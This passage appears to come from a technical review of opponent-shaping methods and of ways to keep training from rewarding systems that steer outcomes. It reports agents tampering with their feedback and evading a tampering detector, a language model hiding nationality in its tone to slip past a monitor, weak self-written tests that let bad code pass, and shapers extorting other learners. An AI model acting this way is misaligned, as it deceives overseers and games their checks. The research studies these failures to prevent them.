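When a LOLA player met an ordinary learner, the LOLA player averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. Shaping favoured the LOLA player, but the ordinary learner also did better than the −1.99 it got against another ordinary learner.

The Coin Game is a harder test with neural-network players. A red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80% of the coins LOLA players took were their own colour.

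LOLA's calculation needs the other player's weights, payoffs and learning rule, which a real competitor would rarely share. Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the weights by fitting a model to the other player's observed actions. With this version, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%.

### When both players shape

A LOLA player assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner. This is false when both use LOLA. Letcher and colleagues built a small game to show the damage, in which two people pedal a tandem while facing opposite directions. Their efforts are x and y, and their losses, which they want to minimize, are

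L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Ordinary learners settle where x + y = 1, with an average loss of 0. At that point, each player's loss would fall if the other pedalled less. If player 1 pedals harder, player 2's gradient step reduces player 2's effort. LOLA takes this response into account, which pushes player 1 to pedal harder. Both players update this way, so neither eases off as much as the other's update predicts. With a step size of 0.1, the total effort settles at 4/3 and the average loss rises to 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

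The remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, multiplies the influence term by a number between 0 and 1. The number shrinks when the influence term would push against LookAhead's update and when the ordinary gradients are close to zero, so the influence term fades out near a point where ordinary learners would stop. The method reached an average loss of 0 on the tandem and learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA, whereas LookAhead players, which have no influence term, mostly defected.

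Another remedy is to correct the false assumption. A player could assume that the other uses LOLA, or that the other assumes the player uses LOLA, and so on. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that this sequence need not converge. On the tandem with a step size of 1 and x + y = 1, an ordinary learner does not change its effort. A LOLA player increases its effort by 4, and the next two levels of reasoning give increases of 12 and 28.

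COLA avoids the sequence by training two neural networks, one for each player, to output mutually consistent updates, meaning that each is the gradient step its player would take if it correctly anticipated the other's update. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent players can still be arrogant, although researchers had suspected that LOLA's arrogance came from its false assumption. Solving the consistency equations for the tandem with a step size of 0.1 gives one consistent pair of updates that settles at a total effort of 1.17 and an average loss of 0.2. This loss is less than half of LOLA's but still higher than that of ordinary learning.

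Consistency helped more in some other games. In the Ultimatum game, one player can offer to split $10 equally or to keep $8 of it, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. COLA was the only method that reliably reached the equal split when each player assumed the other would make large updates, but every method reached the unequal split when the assumed updates were small.

The assumed step size also mattered in the prisoner's dilemma. When it was as low as 0.03, every method ended in mutual defection. The simplified game suggests why. With η at 0.03, the influence term for p is only about 0.12, too small to outweigh the direct term of −0.48, so player 1 learns to cooperate less even after player 2 has cooperated.

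### The same behaviour with different weights

LOLA's result can also depend on how a player stores its behaviour. Suppose player 2 in the matching game stores a weight w and plays y = w/2. It can still play the same numbers, but the slope of its payoff with respect to w is half as steep, and each change in w moves y by only half as much. One update therefore closes an eighth of the gap between y and x instead of half. A LOLA player would now settle at x = 0.125 with a payoff of about 0.117, although player 2 still ends up matching x.

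This is a bigger problem when player 1 has to infer player 2's behaviour from its actions, because many different sets of weights would explain those actions equally well. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) shows that two neural networks with identical behaviour but different weights can get very different LOLA updates. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA reliably found tit-for-tat when each weight controlled one probability, but never found it after the researchers mixed the weights together, even though every strategy was still available.

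POLA measures the size of an update by how much behaviour changes. Player 2's predicted update is the new policy that minimizes its loss plus a penalty for departing from its current behaviour. Player 1 chooses its own update in the same way, while anticipating player 2's. Both calculations depend on the weights only through the behaviour they produce, so two players with the same behaviour get the same update.

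Computing this exactly is usually impossible, so the practical versions take many small gradient steps and differentiate through the predicted steps. In a prisoner's dilemma where recurrent networks could remember the whole game, POLA players almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a program that always defects. LOLA players often learned to defect against each other. POLA also worked with a fitted model of the other player, though slightly less well in the Coin Game. Its main drawback is that each update usually requires many simulated games.

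### Longer foresight and less noise

LOLA differentiates through only one update, and the matching game shows how much that can miss. Differentiating through more updates multiplies more slopes together, so the gradient can explode, as it can in a long physics simulation. If both players did this, each would also have to differentiate through the other's differentiation, and so on indefinitely.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by sampling. Its method, M-FOS, treats each complete repeated game as a single move in a larger game. Between repeated games, the other player learns as usual, and M-FOS chooses its policy for the next game. A standard trial-and-error method such as PPO trains M-FOS to maximize its total payoff over, for example, 100 of the other player's updates. No derivative passes through those updates, but they affect the total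 payoff, so the training includes a sampled influence term with a long horizon.

M-FOS uses one component to play and another to choose policies. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced SHAPER, which combines the two in one recurrent network whose memory persists while the other player learns.

In a complex game, LOLA also has to estimate the mixed second derivative from samples. It multiplies player 2's total reward by the gradients of the log-probabilities of player 1's and player 2's actions. The estimate is right on average, but its noise makes learning unstable and may explain why LOLA learned tit-for-tat less often with sampled gradients than with exact ones.

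A different way to reduce the noise is to change the assumption about the other player. *LOQA* (2024) assumes that it favours actions with high estimated future reward. Player 1 can then influence its choices by changing those estimates, with no need to predict a weight update. Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method, reduces this kind of shaping to a small change in ordinary policy-gradient training. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turns out than the policy's average. As Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, player i replaces its advantage at time t with

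Aⁱₜ + βγ Σⱼ (Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aⁱₖ) Aʲₜ

where β sets the strength of shaping, γ is the discount factor, j runs over the other players and k runs over earlier times.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and +2 for player 2, and βγ is 0.5. If player 1's discounted past advantages add up to +2, the new value is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = +1, so training encourages player 1 to cooperate. If they add up to −2, the new value is −1 + 0.5 × (−2) × 2 = −3, so training discourages it. Player 1 learns to help player 2 after things have gone well for player 1 and to hurt player 2 after they have gone badly, which gives player 2 a reason to make things go well for player 1.

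Duque and colleagues applied the method to a simulated economy in which companies decide how much to spend on slowing climate change and investors choose which companies to fund. The method produced more total wealth than the others they tried. But selfish behaviour hardly reduced total wealth in the original simulation, which left little for shaping to improve, so the researchers made climate spending 70 times as effective to create a conflict between private and common interests.

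### Shaping what others believe

A learner can also influence other players by changing what they believe. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, May 2026) studies games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, where spies try to pass as loyal players. Its method, D-BOS, assumes that observers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and differentiates through those updates.

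Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be a spy or loyal, and the player does something that spies do 60% of the time and loyal players do 20% of the time. The observer's belief that the player is a spy rises to 75%. If spies did it only 40% of the time, the belief would rise to 67%. The belief therefore depends on the spy's policy, and D-BOS multiplies the slope of that relationship by the slope of a critic, which predicts future reward from a given state of belief.

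Sane and colleagues prove that the gradient splits into a direct term and a shaping term for any other player whose internal state changes differentiably. LOLA is the case where that state is a set of weights. The state can also be a belief about a few possible roles, which is much smaller than a neural network and can be updated without a mixed second derivative. But errors can still grow with the number of steps predicted. If the model of an observer is wrong by up to ε in the log-probability of each action, the error in the predicted belief can reach 2kε after k steps.

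| Training method | Win rate in Avalon | Win rate in Rescue-the-General |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, without shaping | 34% | 10% |
| Fixed reward for deception | 24% | 5% |
| D-BOS, 1 step ahead | 36% | 19% |
| D-BOS, 3 steps ahead | 42% | 21% |
| D-BOS, 5 steps ahead | 41% | 7% |
| D-BOS, 1 step ahead, separate model of each observer | 56% | Not tested |

Rescue-the-General is another hidden-role game, played on a map. The standard errors there are large (14 percentage points for the 21% result), so only the last Avalon result clearly beats PPO. A fixed reward for deception, under which players always hide their roles, did worse than no shaping at all. In D-BOS, task reward determines whether a player hides or reveals its role, and in Avalon a spy may need to hide from enemies while signalling to an ally. All these players learned against each other, so the results don't show how the method would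 do against players it hadn't trained with.

### Who gains from the shaping

LOLA's influence term depends on the direction in which player 2 learns, not on how well off player 2 ends up. Suppose we add x to player 2's payoff in the matching game. Player 2 can't change x, so neither player's updates change. With x at 0.5, player 2 now gains 0.5 from being shaped. If we subtract x instead, player 2 loses 0.5, and the players still make the same moves.

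Both results are possible in the prisoner's dilemma. In the simplified version, player 2 learns to cooperate whenever p − q is above 0.52. If player 1 chooses p = 1 and q = 0, both players lose 1 per round. If it chooses p = 0.55 and q = 0, player 2 still learns to cooperate every time, but player 1 loses only 0.55 per round while player 2 loses 1.9, barely less than the 2 it would lose under mutual defection.

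Mathematicians call strategies of this kind extortion. M-FOS learned one against ordinary learners, and Lu and colleagues know of no earlier method that had done so. M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA. Two M-FOS players trained together learned to cooperate, but they needed a schedule that started each against ordinary learners and gradually replaced those with the other M-FOS player. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also describes shapers exploiting ordinary learners and reciprocating with each other. A player that can shape its opponent's learning in return has a way to make extortion unrewarding for that opponent.

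*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, October 2025) reported the first experiments on shaping between language models. Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and chose each move by outputting a single token. The ordinary learner updated its weights after each 20-round game. The shaper received a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games, to maximize its total reward across them. It learned from samples, without access to the other model's weights and without differentiating through that model's updates.

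| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In matching pennies, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a shaper can succeed only by exploiting the other player. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. Most pairs of ordinary learners settled for hares, while the shaper led its partner to the stag. The shaper had nothing to gain from making its partner worse off. The last row is a prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until mutual cooperation was its best outcome. They also tried rewarding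 the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but this favoured an outcome where the shaper cooperated and its partner defected.

The ordinary learner scored 0.10 in the standard prisoner's dilemma. A player that responds well to a fixed strategy would score at least 1, because always defecting guarantees that much. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back, held steady for a while and then gradually cooperated less. Its partner kept cooperating after cooperation no longer benefited it. The selfish adversary in the earlier trust experiment, which decided how much of people's investments to repay, exploited them in a similar way. Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model and very simple games, so their results don't show whether larger models that can talk to each other would be easier or harder to exploit.

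The most recent method learns the update rule itself. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (November 2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues train a network that reads a player's own experience after each match and outputs changes to its policy. Differentiating through a whole lifetime of matches would make the gradients explode, so they add random noise to these changes and use a score-function gradient to favour the ones that led to higher payoffs. After training, the rule, called DUOS, no longer needs the other player's weights, policy or payoffs.

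In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS led an ordinary learner to cooperate in 93% of rounds by the end while cooperating in only 16% itself. The sequence of changes in DUOS's policy taught the ordinary learner to cooperate. When the researchers froze DUOS at its final policy and replayed the matches from the beginning, the ordinary learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds.

DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself in 93% of rounds overall and in nearly all of the final rounds. This was partly because the researchers gave each copy the average of both payoffs when training it in self-play, so exploiting a copy earned nothing extra. Against other players, they credited DUOS with only its own payoff. Self-play made up 40% of the initial training and games against ordinary learners another 40%, so the training covered both cooperation and exploitation.

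Lee and colleagues also ran tournaments against earlier methods. They left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment because their implementations of both failed checks against published results. DUOS had the best average score among the four methods that played all five games, but it didn't always shape its opponents' learning. In the Coin Game, the learned rule was almost identical to ordinary REINFORCE.

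In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses out, but both do worst if neither swerves. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against ordinary learners, which can learn to swerve, and they drove straight in the tournament. DUOS didn't give way to them, so those matches mostly ended in crashes.

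## Cutting the path from output to outcome, and how influence returns

Opponent-shaping methods add an influence term on purpose. Developers of forecasters and assistants often want to remove this term, so that training doesn't push a system to change the outcomes that determine its score. If training differentiates through the outcome, a stop-gradient there removes the term and leads to fixed points. It has no effect when training uses sampled scores, because each score already includes the output's effect on the outcome. Developers then have to change the training data or what the score measures.

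### Predicting what has already happened

Steven Byrnes's 2021 essay *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* recommends training predictive models on events that have already happened, which it calls postdiction. Language models learn this way from existing text, as the newspaper's forecaster did from the archive. This training gives a model no incentive to steer outcomes.

A model trained this way can still learn to forecast more accurately and further ahead as training corrects its errors. People who act on its forecasts will change outcomes, but training never rewarded the model for forecasts with convenient effects.

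Byrnes's other argument is the row-hammering one described earlier. Under backpropagation, unlike under trial and error, a network that began this kind of tampering by chance would be as likely to stop as to continue. The essay calls this an improvement but not a complete solution. The argument offers little protection for models that learn from sampled rewards, since that is a form of trial and error.

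In the essay, Byrnes also asks whether the same principle could work for an assistant. Developers would differentiate through the assistant's sincere helpfulness, but not through its telling users what they want to hear. Byrnes had no proposal for how to do this.

### Scoring an action without some of its effects

A system that acts in the world can't learn only from the past. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring an action without counting some of its effects. It calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A user's political beliefs might be an example.

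The analysis uses a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. To cut the path, the program calculates the reward the action would earn if the delicate part had instead developed as it would after some default action.

Suppose a news app can show an angry article or a balanced one. The angry article gets 4 clicks today and makes the user angrier, which leads to 10 clicks tomorrow. The balanced article gets 5 clicks today and 5 tomorrow. Ordinary training favors the angry article, by 14 clicks to 10. If the balanced article is the default, the path-specific score counts tomorrow's clicks as if the user had not become angrier. The angry article then scores 4 + 5 = 9, which is less than the balanced article's 10.

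Because this method changes the score itself, it also works with trial-and-error training. But the method requires knowing how the user's views would have developed after the default action. Experiments can't generally measure this for effects more than one step ahead, so a causal model of the user is needed. The learned user model that Carroll and colleagues tested estimated this kind of counterfactual well for one recommender and badly for another.

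Removing the incentive also doesn't remove the effect. If the angry article got 6 clicks today, it would win by 11 to 10, and the user would still become angrier. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but withstands random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but proving that any system is stable remains an open problem.

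### Approval in place of outcomes

An agent may also be able to tamper with its own feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start with a supervisor who rates each action by how useful it will be in the long run. At every step, the program draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one of them, and the supervisor rates the other, k. The update uses only the rated action:

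θ ← θ + α · d · ∇log π(k)

Here α is the step size and d is the rating that reaches the program, including any effect of tampering.

Suppose a robot can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. It currently does each half the time. If the supervisor rates the action the robot actually takes, pressing the button earns 10 and working earns 1, so training encourages pressing. With decoupled approval, the robot presses the button half the time whichever action the supervisor is rating, which adds an average of 5 to both ratings. Working then averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so training encourages working.

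The extra 5 cancels for the same reason that a constant baseline doesn't bias a score-function gradient. Treutlein and Hudson compare the method to a stop-gradient in front of the approval signal and note that it could serve as one when scores are not differentiable.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. An assistant that persuades its user to enjoy flattery breaks this assumption, because it raises the rating of flattery more than that of other replies. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering violate the assumption.

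They tested the method in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so an agent can change its feedback by moving a block.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
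| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that a tampering rate of 6% is accidental, since that agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. Most of the improvement came from rating actions one at a time. Agents trained on approval tampered when they came across a block, but didn't look for one. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. In a version based on Q-learning, it reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The agent trained with a detector learned to avoid detection by moving each block a little at a time.

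The supervisor in these tests was a network that had learned from the true rewards, so its ratings were unusually well informed. A human supervisor would often have to guess an action's long-term value.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models that work in several steps. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action only on that step's reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

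In one test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the final decision also trained the rewriting step, and the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it stressed how little disposable income the teacher had. The monitor almost never objected. With MONA, the model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

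In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. The MONA model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of tests.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried a seemingly sensible way to improve the approval rating in the loan task. They had a frozen model make the decision from the rewritten application and used the result to rate the rewriting step. Although no gradient passed through the frozen model, the trained model learned to put nationality into the tone of its text, and the frozen model's decisions began to depend on it. The rating had become a measured outcome, so sampled updates again included the influence term.

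Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what follows from it. This conflicts with the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, which reduced misleading shopping advice by rating the advice after simulating the purchase. Farquhar and colleagues prefer other remedies for such single-step problems, because feedback from outcomes can reward plans that nobody understands.

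MONA also prevents a model from learning good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to top players but proved brilliant. MONA doesn't stop single-step tricks, such as code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they would improve monitoring first.

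### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies learning from a fixed record to a whole system, called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. The paper gives a design and a mathematical argument, but no trained system yet.

The main requirement is consequence-invariant training. The loss, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on the real, predicted or desired consequences of using the Predictor's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays badly for Brazil to make it happen. A Predictor trained on a fixed dataset is not rewarded for making its predictions come true in this way.

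The Predictor is still allowed to forecast the consequences of its own answers. The design permits this by treating the publication of an answer as an intervention, an event that someone causes from outside the model. This makes "How likely is a bank run if we publish 10%?" a different question from "How likely is a bank run?" The intervention can change the Predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past. If training simulates the effects of a published answer, the training signal must not flow back through that answer into the Predictor.

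A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for an answer q that the Predictor would still give after taking its publication into account:

q = Q(y | x, publish q)

where Q is the Predictor's probability for statement y in context x. In the newspaper example, the solutions are the fixed points 10%, 60% and 90%. The scaffold chooses among them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. It would then publish 10%. The scaffold also withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm by too much. The system as a whole can therefore still steer outcomes, but through rules that people have written down.

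Training might also produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it, with the scaffold's safety check in place, would raise the odds of the specified harm above a set limit. Suppose we group all possible Predictors by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a group. At any point in training,

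probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which is no limit at all. The proof only averages over the groups, so the safety argument depends on C and R being small, and nobody can calculate either for a real network.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the safety check must miss 100 dangerous turns for each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as a rough heuristic. In a real network, one blind spot for slowly developing harm could cause thousands of these errors.

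Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. To make this precise, they require training to treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a relabelling of equally likely futures. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the published forecast. A Predictor that satisfies this symmetry can't push the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5. But it can push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection is therefore weaker for outcomes that have no equally likely counterpart.

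The argument also assumes that perfectly honest answers would be safe with the scaffold's check in place, and that nobody has slanted the data or the Predictor's starting beliefs. Developers need a reliable way to separate verified facts in the data from claims that somebody made. The paper sets requirements for this step but gives no finished algorithm. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors.

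One objection Bengio and colleagues answer is that accurate prediction is also a goal, which a capable system might pursue by making the world more predictable. They reply that training never favours a Predictor for what happens after its release, and that later events can enter only as ordinary records in the dataset for a new training run. This reply follows from the procedure, provided developers obey it. They must also avoid choosing their next Predictor by how well earlier ones performed in use, which would be natural for a company to do.

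Another objection is that a network might develop a hidden goal that training never rewarded. The reply is that pursuing it would require the same rare pattern of coordinated errors, so this answer again relies on C and R. A network's answers might also fail to reflect what it has learned internally. To address this, the system explains its predictions in plain-language statements, which the Predictor also has to evaluate consistently. The researchers concede that this can't reveal knowledge the network is unable to put into words.

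### Drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts

Adding later events to the training data can bring influence back even if nobody selects for it. In an example from *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, people secretly read a model's stock forecasts while it learns. They buy a stock when the model predicts its price will rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. The model's forecasts of rises therefore come true more often than its forecasts of falls, and it gradually stops predicting falls.

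Suppose a stock would rise on half of all days if nobody responded to the forecast. People buy whenever the forecast chance of a rise is above 50%, which increases the true chance to 90%. Training pulls any lower forecast up towards 50%. A few rises in a row can then push the forecast past 50%, so people start buying and training pulls it towards 90%. This happens even though the updates contain only the direct term, and both 50% and 90% are accurate forecasts once people have responded. The forecast drifts mainly upwards because people respond only when it is above 50%.

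Byrnes suggests three remedies. People can wait until the model has stopped learning before they look at its forecasts. They can look earlier but avoid decisions that could affect its later training data. Or they can tell the model that they read the forecast and bought the stock, so it can learn the real reason for the rise. The last remedy resembles Scientist AI's approach, which treats published answers as interventions. The model may still make mistakes while it is learning how people respond.

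### Selection between learners

Selection can create pressure to steer even when every learner is short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive were absent, and they show that changing the training procedure can reveal it. In the number-guessing test described earlier, population-based training revealed the incentive by copying the most successful learners.

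Their other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more in the current round but one point less in the next, so steady cooperation averages 0 and steady defection averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agent with REINFORCE on the current round's reward alone, so it was supposed to learn to defect. With this training alone, agents almost always did. When the researchers added selection through population-based training, agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent copying.

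Agents cooperated even when the program selected among them after every round, so selection over several rounds does not fully explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues think it happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which raises its current reward. Selection then attributes the benefit of the earlier move to the current policy.

Two further experiments separated these explanations. In one, a second REINFORCE process replaced population-based training and adjusted the agents to maximize their total reward over an interval. Agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round. The other used Q-learning with no selection and a discount factor of zero, which gives future rewards no weight. When the starting point was chosen to make cooperation possible, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. A discount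 factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. An agent that cooperates still gives up half a point, but the next agent in that copy gets the benefit, so selection favours defectors. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level without selection in both tests, and it eliminated the failures in Q-learning. It was less reliable in populations of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

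Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender learned to predict which article a user would click, and its prediction determined which article appeared at the top. Users returned more often if they liked the top article, and seeing it increased their interest in its topic. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by learning what users liked, by changing their interests or by driving away users who were hard to predict.

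The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without population-based training. Recommenders trained with it became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate and less among those below that level. This pattern held when the simulation began with similar numbers of each user type and let the mix of users change faster than their interests.

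Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes. Without selection, it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the simulated audience start out identical but develop differently, so a recommender that suits one may not suit the next. Real audiences differ too, so this failure is more relevant to actual recommenders than the success in the two small tests.

### Search and generalization

Hudson lists selection as one of four ways that influence can return without a gradient through the outcome. Selection can also happen outside a training program. If customers keep subscribing to the rating agencies with the best records, agencies whose forecasts make events more predictable will tend to survive, even if none of them intended that effect.

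A model may also search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. In the newspaper example, a search that included the depositors' reaction would choose 100%, the optimum that gradient descent starting from 10% did not reach. That forecast would make a bank run almost certain. Developers could build such a search into a model, or the model could learn one during training.

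Influence can also return if developers create powerful models without gradient-based updates. If evolution strategies used scores from live events, for example, those scores would include the model's effect on the events. Treutlein and Hudson warn that an automated search for good training settings could have a similar effect. If the search ranks settings by their total loss during live training, it will favour those that lead to steering, even if all of them use a stop-gradient.

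The remaining way for influence to return is through generalization. Suppose one forecaster reports what it believes and another reports whatever will score best. Their forecasts are identical on an archive of past events, where honest reporting gets the best expected score. They differ only when forecasts affect outcomes, so we can't tell from the archive which kind training has produced.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that training could produce a deceptive model with goals in the outside world because such a model is a simple solution, even if nothing rewards those goals. Byrnes replied that predicting past events doesn't require planning real-world actions, so a model without that ability should be simpler and score just as well. The commenter thought that planning might emerge from skills that prediction requires anyway, such as modelling the world and searching through strategies.

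Language models have already learned to steer without a gradient through the outcome when trained on sampled rewards. Examples include the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings, and Farquhar and colleagues' model with the frozen decision-maker. Current models do not seem to have been tested directly for learned search, or for generalization from past events to forecasts that affect outcomes. One such test would train a model only on past events, then tell it how customers respond to its delivery forecasts. With the response function 0.28 + 0.3p, a forecast of 40% would be consistent with honest reporting, while one near 32.5% would suggest steering.
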